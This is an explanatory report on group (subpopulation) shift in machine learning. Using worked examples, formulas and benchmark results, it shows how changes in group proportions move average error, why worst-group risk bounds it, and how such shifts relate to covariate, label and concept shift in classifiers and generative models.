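# Group shift: how model performance changes across subpopulations, and what generative AI changes

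## Background: data distributions, groups and generative models

Group shift, which many researchers call "subpopulation shift", occurs when the shares of data from identifiable subpopulations change between a machine-learning model's training and its use. For example, a company might train a speech recognizer mostly on recordings of native speakers and then sell it in a city where half the customers learned the language as adults. The program hasn't changed, but its average accuracy falls because more of its input comes from the speakers it makes the most mistakes on. Researchers developed most of the theory for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a few fixed categories. Group shift is now also a concern for generative models, which write text or draw pictures on request. Almost a billion people use general-purpose systems of this kind, according to the *International AI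 Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Distributions, loss and risk

A machine-learning model is a function from inputs to outputs that developers fit to examples rather than write by hand. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input $x$, such as a photograph, with the correct output $y$, called the label. A data distribution, written $P(x, y)$, assigns a probability to every such pair. It describes how often each photograph appears with each label. Nobody can write down this distribution for real photographs, so developers know it only through the sample they collected.

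A loss function puts a number on how bad a single prediction is. The plainest one is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss, meaning the average over everything the distribution could produce:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is just the error rate. Developers cannot compute it, because they do not have $P$. They can compute the average loss over their $n$ training examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk:

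$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Ordinary training tries to minimize this second quantity, in the hope that the first will be small too. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

The hope rests on the assumption that the training examples and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this as the default case and illustrates it with a cat door. A company trains a cat detector on pictures of cats and dogs, installs it in a customer's home and never updates it. To check such a model before release, developers hold back some examples as a test set. The average loss on that set is an unbiased estimate of the risk under $P$, provided nobody used the set to choose the model. The estimate may be of little use if the pets at the door come from a different distribution.

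*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes testing, which simulates real use in a laboratory, from deployment, where the model's environment can change over time. In one example, a system recognizes the staff of an office. New pictures of the same people in different poses are "in-distribution", while a picture of a colleague who wears a party costume for the first time is "out-of-distribution".

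If the distribution can change arbitrarily, no method can help. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a world where, from tomorrow, every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, but the pictures stay the same. Nothing in the new pictures could reveal the change. Researchers therefore study restricted kinds of change, three of which have standard names.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and output, $P(y|x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and has to work at night. In a label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of inputs given the label, $P(x|y)$, stays the same. This happens, for example, when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change.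 In a concept shift, $P(y|x)$ changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to mark a negative opinion but becomes slang for something good.

### What counts as a group

A group is a subpopulation of the data identified by an attribute, a label, or both. The attribute may be on record, like the age in a patient's file or the region in a customer's account, or it may be evident in the input itself, like a message in Swahili or a recording with a Glasgow accent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Change is Hard*, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, that research on subpopulations differs in which of these definitions it uses, and that the choice leads to quite different problems. Work on fairness usually defines groups by a demographic attribute, work on rare categories by the label alone, and work on misleading patterns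 in the data by both attribute and label.

A group can consist of things other than people, such as images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. They gave most birds of each type the matching background, water or land. The label (waterbird or landbird) and the attribute (water or land background) define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

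The same paper divides MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, into groups. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether a negation word such as "never" or "nothing" occurs. Of the 206,175 pairs, 1,521 contain a negation word and have a second sentence that follows from the first. Groups that make up around one percent of the data or less are common in this research. NICO++, an image dataset used in *Change is Hard*, even has groups with no training examples, so a model is tested on groups it was not trained on.

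How people identify a group also determines when they can do it. A recorded attribute is available only if someone asked for it, and online services often did not. Dialect is present in every message, but a person or another program has to recognize it. When a group depends on the label, people need the label to identify the group. Whoever runs the bird classifier cannot assign a new picture to "waterbirds on land" without already knowing that the bird is a waterbird, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine. Sagawa and colleagues therefore assume that developers know the groups of their training examples, but that the model never receives the group as an input when it is in use.

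### Why ordinary training weights groups by their frequency

Suppose that every example belongs to exactly one group. (Real people belong to many at once, so this takes some care in drawing the lines.) Write $\pi_g$ for the group proportion, the share of the training data that comes from group $g$, and $R_g$ for the group risk, the model's expected loss within that group. The overall risk is then a weighted average:

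$$R(f) = \sum_g \pi_g R_g(f)$$

ERM minimizes the empirical version of this sum, which weights each group's loss only by the group's proportion. Lowering the error rate by ten percentage points in a group that supplies 90 percent of the data lowers the average error rate by nine points, while the same improvement in a group that supplies 1 percent lowers it by only a tenth of a point. ERM therefore favors a model that does slightly better on the large group and much worse on the small one, as long as the average error falls.

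*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example. Everyone in one group has the value 1, and everyone in the other has the value −1. The model outputs a single number $\theta$ for everyone, and each person's loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and their value. If the groups are the same size, the average loss is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where everyone's loss is 1. If 90 percent of people have the value 1 instead, the best $\theta$ is 0.8, which lowers the majority's loss to 0.04 and raises the minority's to 3.24. The average loss falls from 1 to 0.36, so anyone who looks only at the average will think that performance has improved.

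Hashimoto and colleagues define representation disparity as low overall risk combined with high risk for some small group. Their leading example is a speech recognizer that can be very accurate overall but still make systematically more errors on minority accents.

The toy problem exaggerates the conflict because one number cannot suit both groups. A large neural network can often fit both, in which case the groups' weights matter less during training and any difference between the groups must also have another cause.

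### How developers build a generative model

Language models are the generative models this report discusses most. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train language models in stages. Most companies don't publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can inspect how they were trained.

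Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model is trained to predict each next token in a huge body of text, and its loss is high wherever it gave a low probability to the token that came next. This is still an average loss over training data, with the next token as the label. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled sources and a large collection of academic papers. They then continued training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to make the model handle long documents.

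The developers removed duplicates from the texts they had gathered, set the proportions of the different sources, and repeated texts they rated as high in quality. The share of a dialect or region in the training data therefore depends partly on these decisions, whether or not anyone considered dialects or regions when making them.

A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question it may well produce more questions. Instruction tuning (also called "supervised fine-tuning") teaches it to respond to requests by training it on requests paired with good responses. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same request, where a person or another model has judged one answer to be better. The Olmo team used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Other developers first train a separate model to predict the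 judgments, then tune the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. Olmo 3 also went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a task, a program checks the result (for instance, whether a sum is right), and training makes successful attempts more likely.

Post-training covers everything done to a model after pretraining, and there is no fixed recipe for it. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies six open models, including Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before the preference stage and added a final "alignment" stage. The study also includes a variant of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no instruction tuning. Such differences matter more now because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from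 post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, while earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

The main consequence for studying groups is that a generative model has no single training distribution. Each training stage has its own data and loss, so $\pi_g$ can differ between stages. For example, speakers of a dialect could write 0.5% of the pretraining text, write none of the example answers used in instruction tuning, and make up 5% of the people who compare answers.

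Generative models differ most from classifiers when they are in use. The bird classifier is used to answer the same question about every picture, and each picture has a right answer that someone can look up, so counting errors for each group is easy once the groups are known. A chatbot user can type anything, such as a request for a poem, a tax problem or a description of a rash. Two people with the same problem may word it very differently, and members of different groups may bring different problems. Many requests also have a range of acceptable answers and no official one. The group risk $R_g$ still makes sense as an expected loss, but somebody has to decide which prompts represent the group and what counts as a loss. This is hard to do well even for general performance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or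 risky a system will be in practice.

### A good average over a failing group

In image classification, every question has a known answer, but an average can still hide poor performance on a small group. The task in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, is to tell whether the person has blond hair. Gender and hair colour together give four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that 44 percent of the images show women who are not blond, 14 percent blond women, 41 percent men who are not blond and 1 percent blond men. A rule that called no man blond would therefore be right for about 98 percent of the men but wrong for every blond man.

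Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on 162,770 of these photographs by ERM. It classified 94.8 percent of new photographs from the same distribution correctly. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, was 41.1 percent. That group was the blond men, and random guessing between the task's two possible answers would have been right about 50 percent of the time.

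This problem was hard to detect from the overall score because blond men are so rare in the data that all the errors on them together lowered the average by only about half a percentage point. A model that classified them all correctly, and was otherwise unchanged, would have scored about 95.3 percent. The training results didn't reveal the problem either, since the network classified at least 99.9 percent of the training photographs correctly in each of the four groups, including the 1,387 photographs of blond men.

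## What group shift is and how it changes average performance

The CelebA network's accuracy of 94.8 percent depended on blond men being rare. If they made up 20 percent of the photographs, and the other three groups kept their relative sizes, the same network would classify about 84 percent correctly.

### Competing definitions

Sagawa and colleagues describe the training distribution as a mixture of groups. Each group $g$ has its own distribution $P_g$ over inputs and labels, and the training distribution is

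$$P = \sum_g \pi_g P_g$$

Drawing an example from a mixture takes two steps: pick a group with probability $\pi_g$, then pick an example from that group. Sagawa and colleagues want a model to perform well on every distribution in the set

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_g q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

which contains all possible mixtures of the same groups. For Waterbirds, a new mixture could have far more waterbirds on land. It could not have a third kind of background, and the waterbirds on land would have to look much as they did in training.

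Yang and colleagues define subpopulation shift as a change in the proportions of some subpopulations between training and deployment, and *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses nearly the same words. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the data distribution within each group, $P_g$, is the same before and after the shift, although the verbal definition leaves open whether it can change. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) explicitly assumes that the distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays the same and that only the proportions may differ.

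In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) use "subpopulation shift" for a different problem, in which the test data come from subpopulations that are "entirely absent" from the training data. They merged the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broader ones such as "bear" or "fruit", then randomly split the original classes within each broad class between training and testing. A model might learn the class "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognize a Dalmatian. Santurkar and colleagues also count a change in how well each subpopulation is represented as a subpopulation shift, but treat it as a milder kind that earlier benchmarks had already tested.

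These usages differ on whether a group absent from training counts. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) use one formula for both cases, treating training and test data as mixtures of groups with different weights. They call the change "subpopulation shift" if every group in the test data also had some weight in training, and "domain generalization" if none did. By these definitions, BREEDS tests domain generalization. They acknowledge that the line can blur, since a group may be present in training at a very low frequency. A dataset can also contain both problems. For example, the training and test photographs in their satellite dataset come from different years but from the same regions of the world.

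Even a single paper can use the term in two ways. Yang and colleagues define the shift by proportions, yet one of their types of subpopulation shift covers attributes with no training examples. This fits their definition, since a rise from zero is a change in proportion, but developers cannot learn from or measure a group they have no data on. In the formal model of *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) pair each subpopulation in training with a different one in use, such as "Poodles eating dog food" with "Labradors eating meat". Their introduction, however, mentions an ordinary change of proportions, in which a "vehicle" class goes from half cars and half motorcycles to 10 percent cars and 90 percent motorcycles.

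Names for group shift also vary. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) treats "group shift" and "subpopulation shift" as synonyms and gives the example of a rural clinic and a general hospital, whose patients differ in demographic mix. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) calls the same change "demographic shift" and distinguishes it from a change within a group, such as a disease becoming more common among its members.

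Some researchers use the term more broadly, for any performance gap between groups. Santurkar and colleagues' list of research on subpopulation shifts includes work on whether models perform equally well across groups. A model can perform unequally even on new data from its own training distribution, as the CelebA network did. Because of this gap, average performance depends on the mix of groups, but the gap exists whether or not the mix changes.

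From here on, "group shift" means only a change in group proportions. A change in a group's risk, because its data or the model changed, is a within-group change. Both can happen at the same time.

### Splitting a change in average error into two parts

Write $\pi'_g$ for a group's share of the data in use and $R'_g$ for the model's risk on that group in use. The average risk goes from $R = \sum_g \pi_g R_g$ to $R' = \sum_g \pi'_g R'_g$. To separate the effect of the mix from everything else, imagine a halfway point with the new mix but the old group risks. The average risk there is $\sum_g \pi'_g R_g$. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives

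$$R' - R = \Big(\sum_g \pi'_g R_g - \sum_g \pi_g R_g\Big) + \Big(\sum_g \pi'_g R'_g - \sum_g \pi'_g R_g\Big)$$

which simplifies to

$$R' - R = \underbrace{\sum_g (\pi'_g - \pi_g)\,R_g}_{\text{group shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \pi'_g\,(R'_g - R_g)}_{\text{within-group change}}$$

The first sum is the change that the new mix of groups would cause if the model did as well on each group as before. The second is the change caused by the model doing better or worse within groups. The equation is exact for any loss function and any number of groups, as long as each example belongs to exactly one group. Demographers use the same kind of split to compare death rates between countries with different age structures.

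The old risks $R_g$ have to come from data that the developers held back from training. The CelebA network made almost no errors on its training photographs in any group, so every $R_g$ computed from those photographs would be near zero, and the mix of groups would seem to make no difference.

We can illustrate group shift with invented numbers for the speech recognizer from the beginning. Native speakers supply 95 percent of the recordings, and people who learned the language as adults supply 5 percent. The program gets 3 percent of the first group's recordings wrong and 40 percent of the second group's, so its average error is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 4.85 percent. If the company then sells the program in a city where the split is 70 to 30, the average error rises to 14.1 percent, although no individual speaker gets worse results.

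Suppose that the second group's error also rises to 50 percent, perhaps because the new customers talk in noisier places. The average becomes 17.1 percent, an increase of 12.25 percentage points, of which 9.25 come from group shift and 3 from within-group change. The table shows these cases and two others. Shares and error rates are in percent, with native speakers listed first, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

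| Situation | Shares | Error rates | Average error | Group shift | Within-group change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 95 / 5 | 3 / 40 | 4.85 | | |
| New mix | 70 / 30 | 3 / 40 | 14.10 | +9.25 | 0 |
| New mix, second group worse | 70 / 30 | 3 / 50 | 17.10 | +9.25 | +3.00 |
| Old mix, one group better and one worse | 95 / 5 | 2 / 59 | 4.85 | 0 | 0 |
| New mix, both groups better | 70 / 30 | 2 / 35 | 11.90 | +9.25 | −2.20 |

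In the fourth row, the program has become much worse for the second group and now makes errors on 59 percent of its recordings instead of 40. The average doesn't change, because the first group is 19 times as large, so an improvement of one point there cancels a loss of 19 points in the second. The within-group term is also zero, because it too is an average over groups. Detecting the change requires looking at the separate values of $R'_g - R_g$.

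In the last row, by contrast, an update has improved the program for both groups, but the average error has more than doubled because the mix of groups changed at the same time. A company that watched only the average might withdraw the update.

The exact sizes of the two parts depend on a convention. The other possible halfway point combines the old mix with the new group risks. In the third row, it would attribute only 0.5 points to within-group change (a rise of 10 points in a group that supplies 5 percent of the data) and 11.75 to group shift, with the same total. The two versions differ because the second group's share and error rate both rose, and each increase multiplies the effect of the other. The version used here has the advantage that a company can compute its group-shift term before entering a new market, using only the old error rates and a decent estimate of the new customer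 proportions.

Benchmarks can contain a group shift too. Sagawa and colleagues put 5 percent of the waterbirds on land in the training set of Waterbirds. They put half on land in the test set, to have enough photographs to measure accuracy on this rare group. If waterbirds as a whole are equally common in both sets, each point of error on waterbirds on land counts ten times as much in a plain test average as it would under the training mix. Sagawa and colleagues therefore measured each group's accuracy and weighted the results by the training proportions. The 97.3 percent they report for ordinary training is weighted this way. Without the reweighting, anyone comparing training and test accuracy would have confused the effect of the new mix with the model's failure to generalize.

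### How far a new mix can move the average

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, work out how large the group-shift term can get. They assume that the model and the data within each group stay the same, so that only the proportions change. They measure the size of the change by the total variation distance between the old and new proportions:

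$$d_{TV}(\pi', \pi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |\pi'_g - \pi_g|$$

This distance is the share of the data that would have to move from one group to another to turn the old mix into the new one. The factor of one half corrects for the sum counting each move twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for another. Changing the mix from 95/5 to 70/30 gives a distance of 0.25.

The rest of the argument is short. Take the groups whose shares grew and average their risks, with each group weighted by how much it grew. Call this $R_{\text{grew}}$. Do the same for the groups that shrank, and call the result $R_{\text{shrank}}$. The change in the average is then

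$$R' - R = d_{TV}(\pi', \pi)\,(R_{\text{grew}} - R_{\text{shrank}})$$

Both of these averages lie between the lowest group risk, $R_{\min}$, and the highest, $R_{\max}$. Their difference therefore cannot exceed the range of group risks in either direction, which gives the bound

$$|R' - R| \le d_{TV}(\pi', \pi)\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$$

Kim and colleagues call the ratio $(R_{\text{grew}} - R_{\text{shrank}})/(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$ the alignment factor. It lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the data moved toward groups with higher risk and negative when they moved toward groups with lower risk, in which case the average improves.

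With two groups of unequal risk, any shift moves weight from one extreme to the other, so the factor is 1 or −1 and the bound is exact. For the speech recognizer, 0.25 × 37 points gives the 9.25 points in the table.

With more than two groups, the bound can be much higher than the actual change in average error. Suppose a third group of speakers has an error rate of 10 percent, while the other two remain at 3 and 40 percent. If a quarter of the data moves from the group at 3 percent to the group at 10 percent, the average error rises by only 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 points. The distance and the range of risks are the same as before, so the bound is still 9.25 points. The alignment factor is 7/37, or about 0.19.

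A shift between groups, however large, changes the average only if their error rates differ, and when those rates are very different, even a small shift may change it a lot. On the satellite images in WILDS, where the task is to identify how land is used, Koh and colleagues report an accuracy of 55.3 percent for the Americas and 32.8 percent for Africa. At those rates, if Africa's share of the images rises by ten percentage points and the Americas' share falls by the same amount, average accuracy drops by 2.25 points.

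### Why the worst mixture is a single group

To use the bound, developers need to know roughly how far the proportions will move, and often they don't. Sagawa and colleagues ask instead for the worst average risk over all the mixtures in $\mathcal{Q}$. There are infinitely many of these, but finding the worst is easy. The average risk under a mixture with weights $q_g$ satisfies

$$\sum_g q_g R_g \;\le\; \sum_g q_g R_{\max} \;=\; R_{\max}$$

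because replacing each group's risk by the highest one cannot lower the sum, and because the weights add up to 1. The two sides are equal when the worst group has all the weight. Therefore

$$\max_{q}\, \sum_g q_g R_g = \max_g R_g$$

With three groups, the possible mixes form a triangle, and each corner is a mix that contains only one group. The average risk changes at a constant rate along any straight line across the triangle, so it reaches its highest value at a corner.

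The worst-group risk is therefore an upper bound on the average risk under any mixture of the known groups, and nobody has to predict which mixture will occur. In the example, the speech recognizer's average error cannot exceed 40 percent, however the customers divide between the two groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) describes worst-group accuracy as performance under an extreme mixture with all its weight on the group where the model does worst.

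Even when a test set has equal numbers from each group, a model's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on the worst group. Kim and colleagues simulated data in which two common groups each made up 45 percent of the training data and two rare groups each made up 5 percent. They tested TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, on equal numbers from all four groups. Its accuracy averaged about 66 percent across the groups but was about 31 percent on the worst one.

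The extreme mixture is unrealistic for a company's overall average, since its customers are unlikely to all come from one group. If the company is confident that at most 10 percent of its data will move between groups, the earlier bound limits the speech recognizer's error to 4.85 + 0.10 × 37 = 8.55 percent, which is much more informative than 40 percent. The framework of Jo and colleagues allows for such a limit on how far proportions can move, but they leave it out of their experiments because, in the problems they study, researchers usually assume they have no reliable knowledge of the future mix.

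The extreme mixture also occurs in practice. A person who learned the language as an adult belongs to the second group every time they use the program, so they face an error rate near 40 percent whatever the overall average is. The same is true for a language school that buys the program for its students.

### What worst-group risk leaves out

The guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups that developers measured. If a new group was absent from training, the model's risk on it is unknown and may be higher than its risk on any measured group. In BREEDS, Santurkar and colleagues trained standard image networks on some subpopulations of each class and tested them on others, and accuracy dropped by more than 30 percent in most cases. People who sorted the same kinds of images lost only a little accuracy, so the new photographs were still recognizable. Retraining the networks' last layer on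 the new subpopulations recovered only part of the loss.

Cai and colleagues prove that a classifier can generalize to new subpopulations without labels for them, provided that developers have unlabelled examples and the new groups are close enough to the familiar ones. This is an extra assumption about the data, and knowing the risks of the old groups doesn't tell developers whether it holds.

The guarantee also fails if a group's own risk changes. If the speech recognizer's error on the second group rises from 40 to 50 percent, the limit of 40 percent no longer holds. In *TPO*, a paper on preference training for language models, Jian and Yang (2026) describe two changes within a group that can cause this, and distinguish them from changes in group proportions. People in the group may start to send different prompts, or their judgments about which of two answers is better may change. For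 example, a chatbot's users in one country might move from homework questions to tax questions, and might also come to prefer shorter answers. Jian and Yang point out that group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method Sagawa and colleagues use to minimize the worst group's loss, treats the distribution within each group as fixed.

Jo and colleagues argue that this assumption is weakest for rare groups, since a small sample may represent its group poorly even if the group never changes. They found that just dividing a dataset differently into training and test examples could make the leading methods fail on minority groups. Their method allows for some change within each group, and for more in smaller groups, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group. In Waterbirds, the largest group has 3,498 training photographs and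 the smallest has 56, so the allowance for the smallest is about eight times as large. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) takes a similar approach, searching for the worst mix of groups and the worst plausible distribution within each group at the same time.

Whether a change counts as group shift or within-group change also depends on how developers define the groups. Suppose a model misclassifies 5 percent of cars and 25 percent of motorcycles. If motorcycles go from half of all vehicles to 90 percent, the error rate on vehicles rises from 15 to 23 percent. If the developers recorded only "vehicle" and "person" as groups, this is a within-group change, and a limit based on the old 15 percent fails. If they recorded cars and motorcycles separately, it is a group shift, and the new rate is still below the 25 percent already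 measured for motorcycles. With finer groups, the guarantee covers more changes, but there are fewer examples for estimating each group's risk.

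## How group shift differs from covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers define covariate, label and concept shift by how the distribution of inputs and outputs changes. They define group shift only by a change in group proportions, so a group shift can also be any of these three, or a mixture. The type depends on how the groups differ and how much of that difference is visible in the model's input.

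### When a new mix changes P(y|x)

Someone who pools the data and ignores group membership sees the distribution $P(x, y) = \sum_g \pi_g P_g(x, y)$. Dividing by the probability of the input gives

$$P(y|x) = \sum_g w_g(x)\,P_g(y|x), \qquad w_g(x) = \frac{\pi_g P_g(x)}{\sum_h \pi_h P_h(x)}$$

The pooled $P(y|x)$ is an average of the groups' $P_g(y|x)$, weighted by $w_g(x)$, the probability that an input $x$ came from group $g$. These weights depend on the group proportions.

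If every group that can produce the input $x$ has the same $P_g(y|x)$, this is an average of equal numbers, and the weights make no difference. If two of these groups disagree, moving data from one to the other pulls the average toward the second. So $P(y|x)$ is safe from every possible change in proportions only if groups that share an input also share $P_g(y|x)$ for that input. (With three or more groups, a particular change can still leave the average where it was by coincidence.)

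When this condition holds, group shift is a covariate shift, since only the mix of inputs can change. The condition always holds if each input can come from only one group, because every weight is then 0 or 1. When the condition fails, group shift is at least partly a concept shift, because the pooled relation between input and output changes even though the relation inside each group stays the same.

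The same algebra works with $x$ and $y$ swapped. If the groups are the labels, each label occurs in only one group, so $P(x|y)$ cannot change and the group shift is a label shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines subpopulation shift as a change in label frequencies.

Label shift usually changes $P(y|x)$ as well, because sick and healthy people can have the same symptoms. Suppose 5 percent of patients have a disease, and a model correctly gives one patient a 20 percent chance of having it, which is odds of 0.25. If the disease becomes twice as common and its symptoms don't change, the odds for a patient with the same symptoms rise to 0.25 × (10/5) × (95/90), or about 0.53, which is a probability of about 35 percent.

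### Bird photographs and their backgrounds

In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, they gave 95 percent of each type the matching background (oceans and lakes, or bamboo and broadleaf forests) and 5 percent the other. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting numbers of training images:

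| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

For a model that uses the whole picture, the move to the evenly split test set is a covariate shift. Each picture shows both the bird and the background, so it belongs to only one group, and changing how common the groups are doesn't change its label. For example, a pelican in a bamboo forest is a waterbird however rare such pictures are.

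The relation between the background alone and the type of bird is much less stable. In the training set, waterbirds appear in 56 of the 3,554 land pictures (1.6 percent) and 1,057 of the 1,241 water pictures (85 percent). If waterbirds were still 23 percent of all birds but half of each type were on each background, both percentages would be 23. A rule that calls every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird is right for 95 percent of the training pictures but would be right for only half of the pictures in the new mix.

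So whether $P(y|x)$ changes depends on what counts as $x$. *Large Learning Rates* splits the input into core features (here, the bird), whose distribution given the label stays the same, and spurious features (the background), whose distribution given the label changes. It calls any change in $P(x|y)$ a "mechanism shift". By its definitions, moving from the training mix of Waterbirds to an even split of backgrounds is a mechanism shift and not a subpopulation shift, because the share of waterbirds doesn't need to change.

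*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) uses three other categories. In a "spurious correlation", attributes go together in training but not in testing. In "low-data drift", some values of an attribute are rare in training but not in testing, and in "unseen data shift" they are missing from training altogether. If a group is a combination of a label and an attribute, its proportion is

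$$P(\text{label}, \text{attribute}) = P(\text{attribute})\,P(\text{label} \mid \text{attribute})$$

Low-data drift and unseen data shift change the first factor, and spurious correlation changes the second. When groups are defined this way, all three are changes in group proportions.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies the same shifts in combination and gives an extreme example of a spurious correlation. In training, all squares are red, all ellipses yellow and all hearts blue, while in testing every shape is equally likely to have each color. A model that learned only the colors would classify every training example correctly. The training labels are consistent with "square" meaning either the shape or the color red. Reweighting the examples would not help, because the training set has no yellow squares to give more weight to.

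### A message that means different things in two groups

The bird pictures contain everything needed to determine the label, but inputs often don't. Suppose a program reads patients' messages to a clinic and predicts whether each sender has a certain condition. One message, about tiredness and thirst, is equally common in groups A and B. Of the people who send it, 80 percent have the condition in group A but only 30 percent in group B, perhaps because another illness with the same symptoms is common in group B.

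If 90 percent of patients belong to group A, the pooled probability that a sender has the condition is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the clinic's patients become evenly split between the two groups, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. For a program that receives only the messages, the same message now implies a lower probability of the condition, even though neither the illness nor the way people describe it has changed in either group.

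A program that answers "yes" to this message is wrong for 25 percent of senders at the old mix and 45 percent at the new one. Once group A makes up less than 40 percent of patients, the pooled probability is below one half, and "no" becomes the better answer. Even a perfect estimate of the pooled probability, 0.55 at the new mix, is too low for group A and too high for group B. A program given each patient's group could answer "yes" to group A and "no" to group B, and with evenly divided patients it would be wrong for 25 percent of senders instead of 45.

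Adding the group to the input also changes the kind of shift. $P(y|x, g)$ is the same before and after, so for a program that sees both the message and the group, the new mix is a covariate shift. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate shift by $P(y|x, g)$. By that definition, the patient example is a covariate shift even if the program never sees the group. When two papers disagree about whether a dataset contains covariate shift, they may be defining $x$ differently.

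Often nobody has recorded the groups. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) studies this case for a model that moves from one hospital to another, and points out that both $P(y|x)$ and $P(x|y)$ may change. Its method uses proxies, recorded variables that carry some information about the hidden group. In the patient example, a postcode might be one. The method did better than several alternatives in the paper's comparisons, including techniques that assume covariate or label shift.

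### Reweighting and drift alarms

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples whose inputs will be more common in use. If $P(y|x)$ stays the same, and every new kind of input had some chance of appearing in training, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P'}\,[\ell(f(x), y)] = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{P'(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

where $P$ is the old distribution and $P'$ the new one. Developers can thus estimate the risk in use from old labelled examples, and can train a model to minimize it.

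They can find the weights without new labels, for example by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input the probability $p$ of being new, that input's weight is $p/(1-p)$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a classifier of this kind to compare populations in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*.

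This works in principle for the bird photographs. Birds on the other type's background go from 5 to 50 percent of their type, so each of their pictures gets a weight of about 10, while each picture with a matching background gets about 0.53. In practice, this puts half of the total weight on 240 of the 4,795 pictures, 56 of waterbirds and 184 of landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues point out that weights also make little difference if the network already fits every training picture, because ten times a loss near zero is still near zero.

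For the patient messages, reweighting by input fails even with unlimited data. If each message is equally common in both groups, then $P'(x) = P(x)$ however the mix of groups changes, so every weight is 1 and the retrained program would still give the message about tiredness and thirst a probability of 0.75. Weighting by group, with 0.5/0.9 for group A and 0.5/0.1 for group B, would give the correct 0.55, but the clinic would need to know the new proportions and which group each old patient belonged to.

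Alarms for input drift have the same limitation, because they only compare the distribution of new inputs with that of old ones. If users of a bird app start sending more pictures from forests, the alarm may go off even though the app is equally accurate on all four groups and nobody gets worse results. At the clinic, such an alarm would not go off while the share of wrong answers to the message rises from 25 to 45 percent.

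The alarm can also miss a change that harms one group. Suppose the share of senders in group B who have the condition falls from 30 to 10 percent, but their messages look the same. A program that answers "yes" for all of them is now wrong for 90 percent instead of 70. More specialized detectors exist, but Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* that methods for detecting covariate or label shift often assume that nothing else has changed.

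### Prompts that don't reveal who is asking

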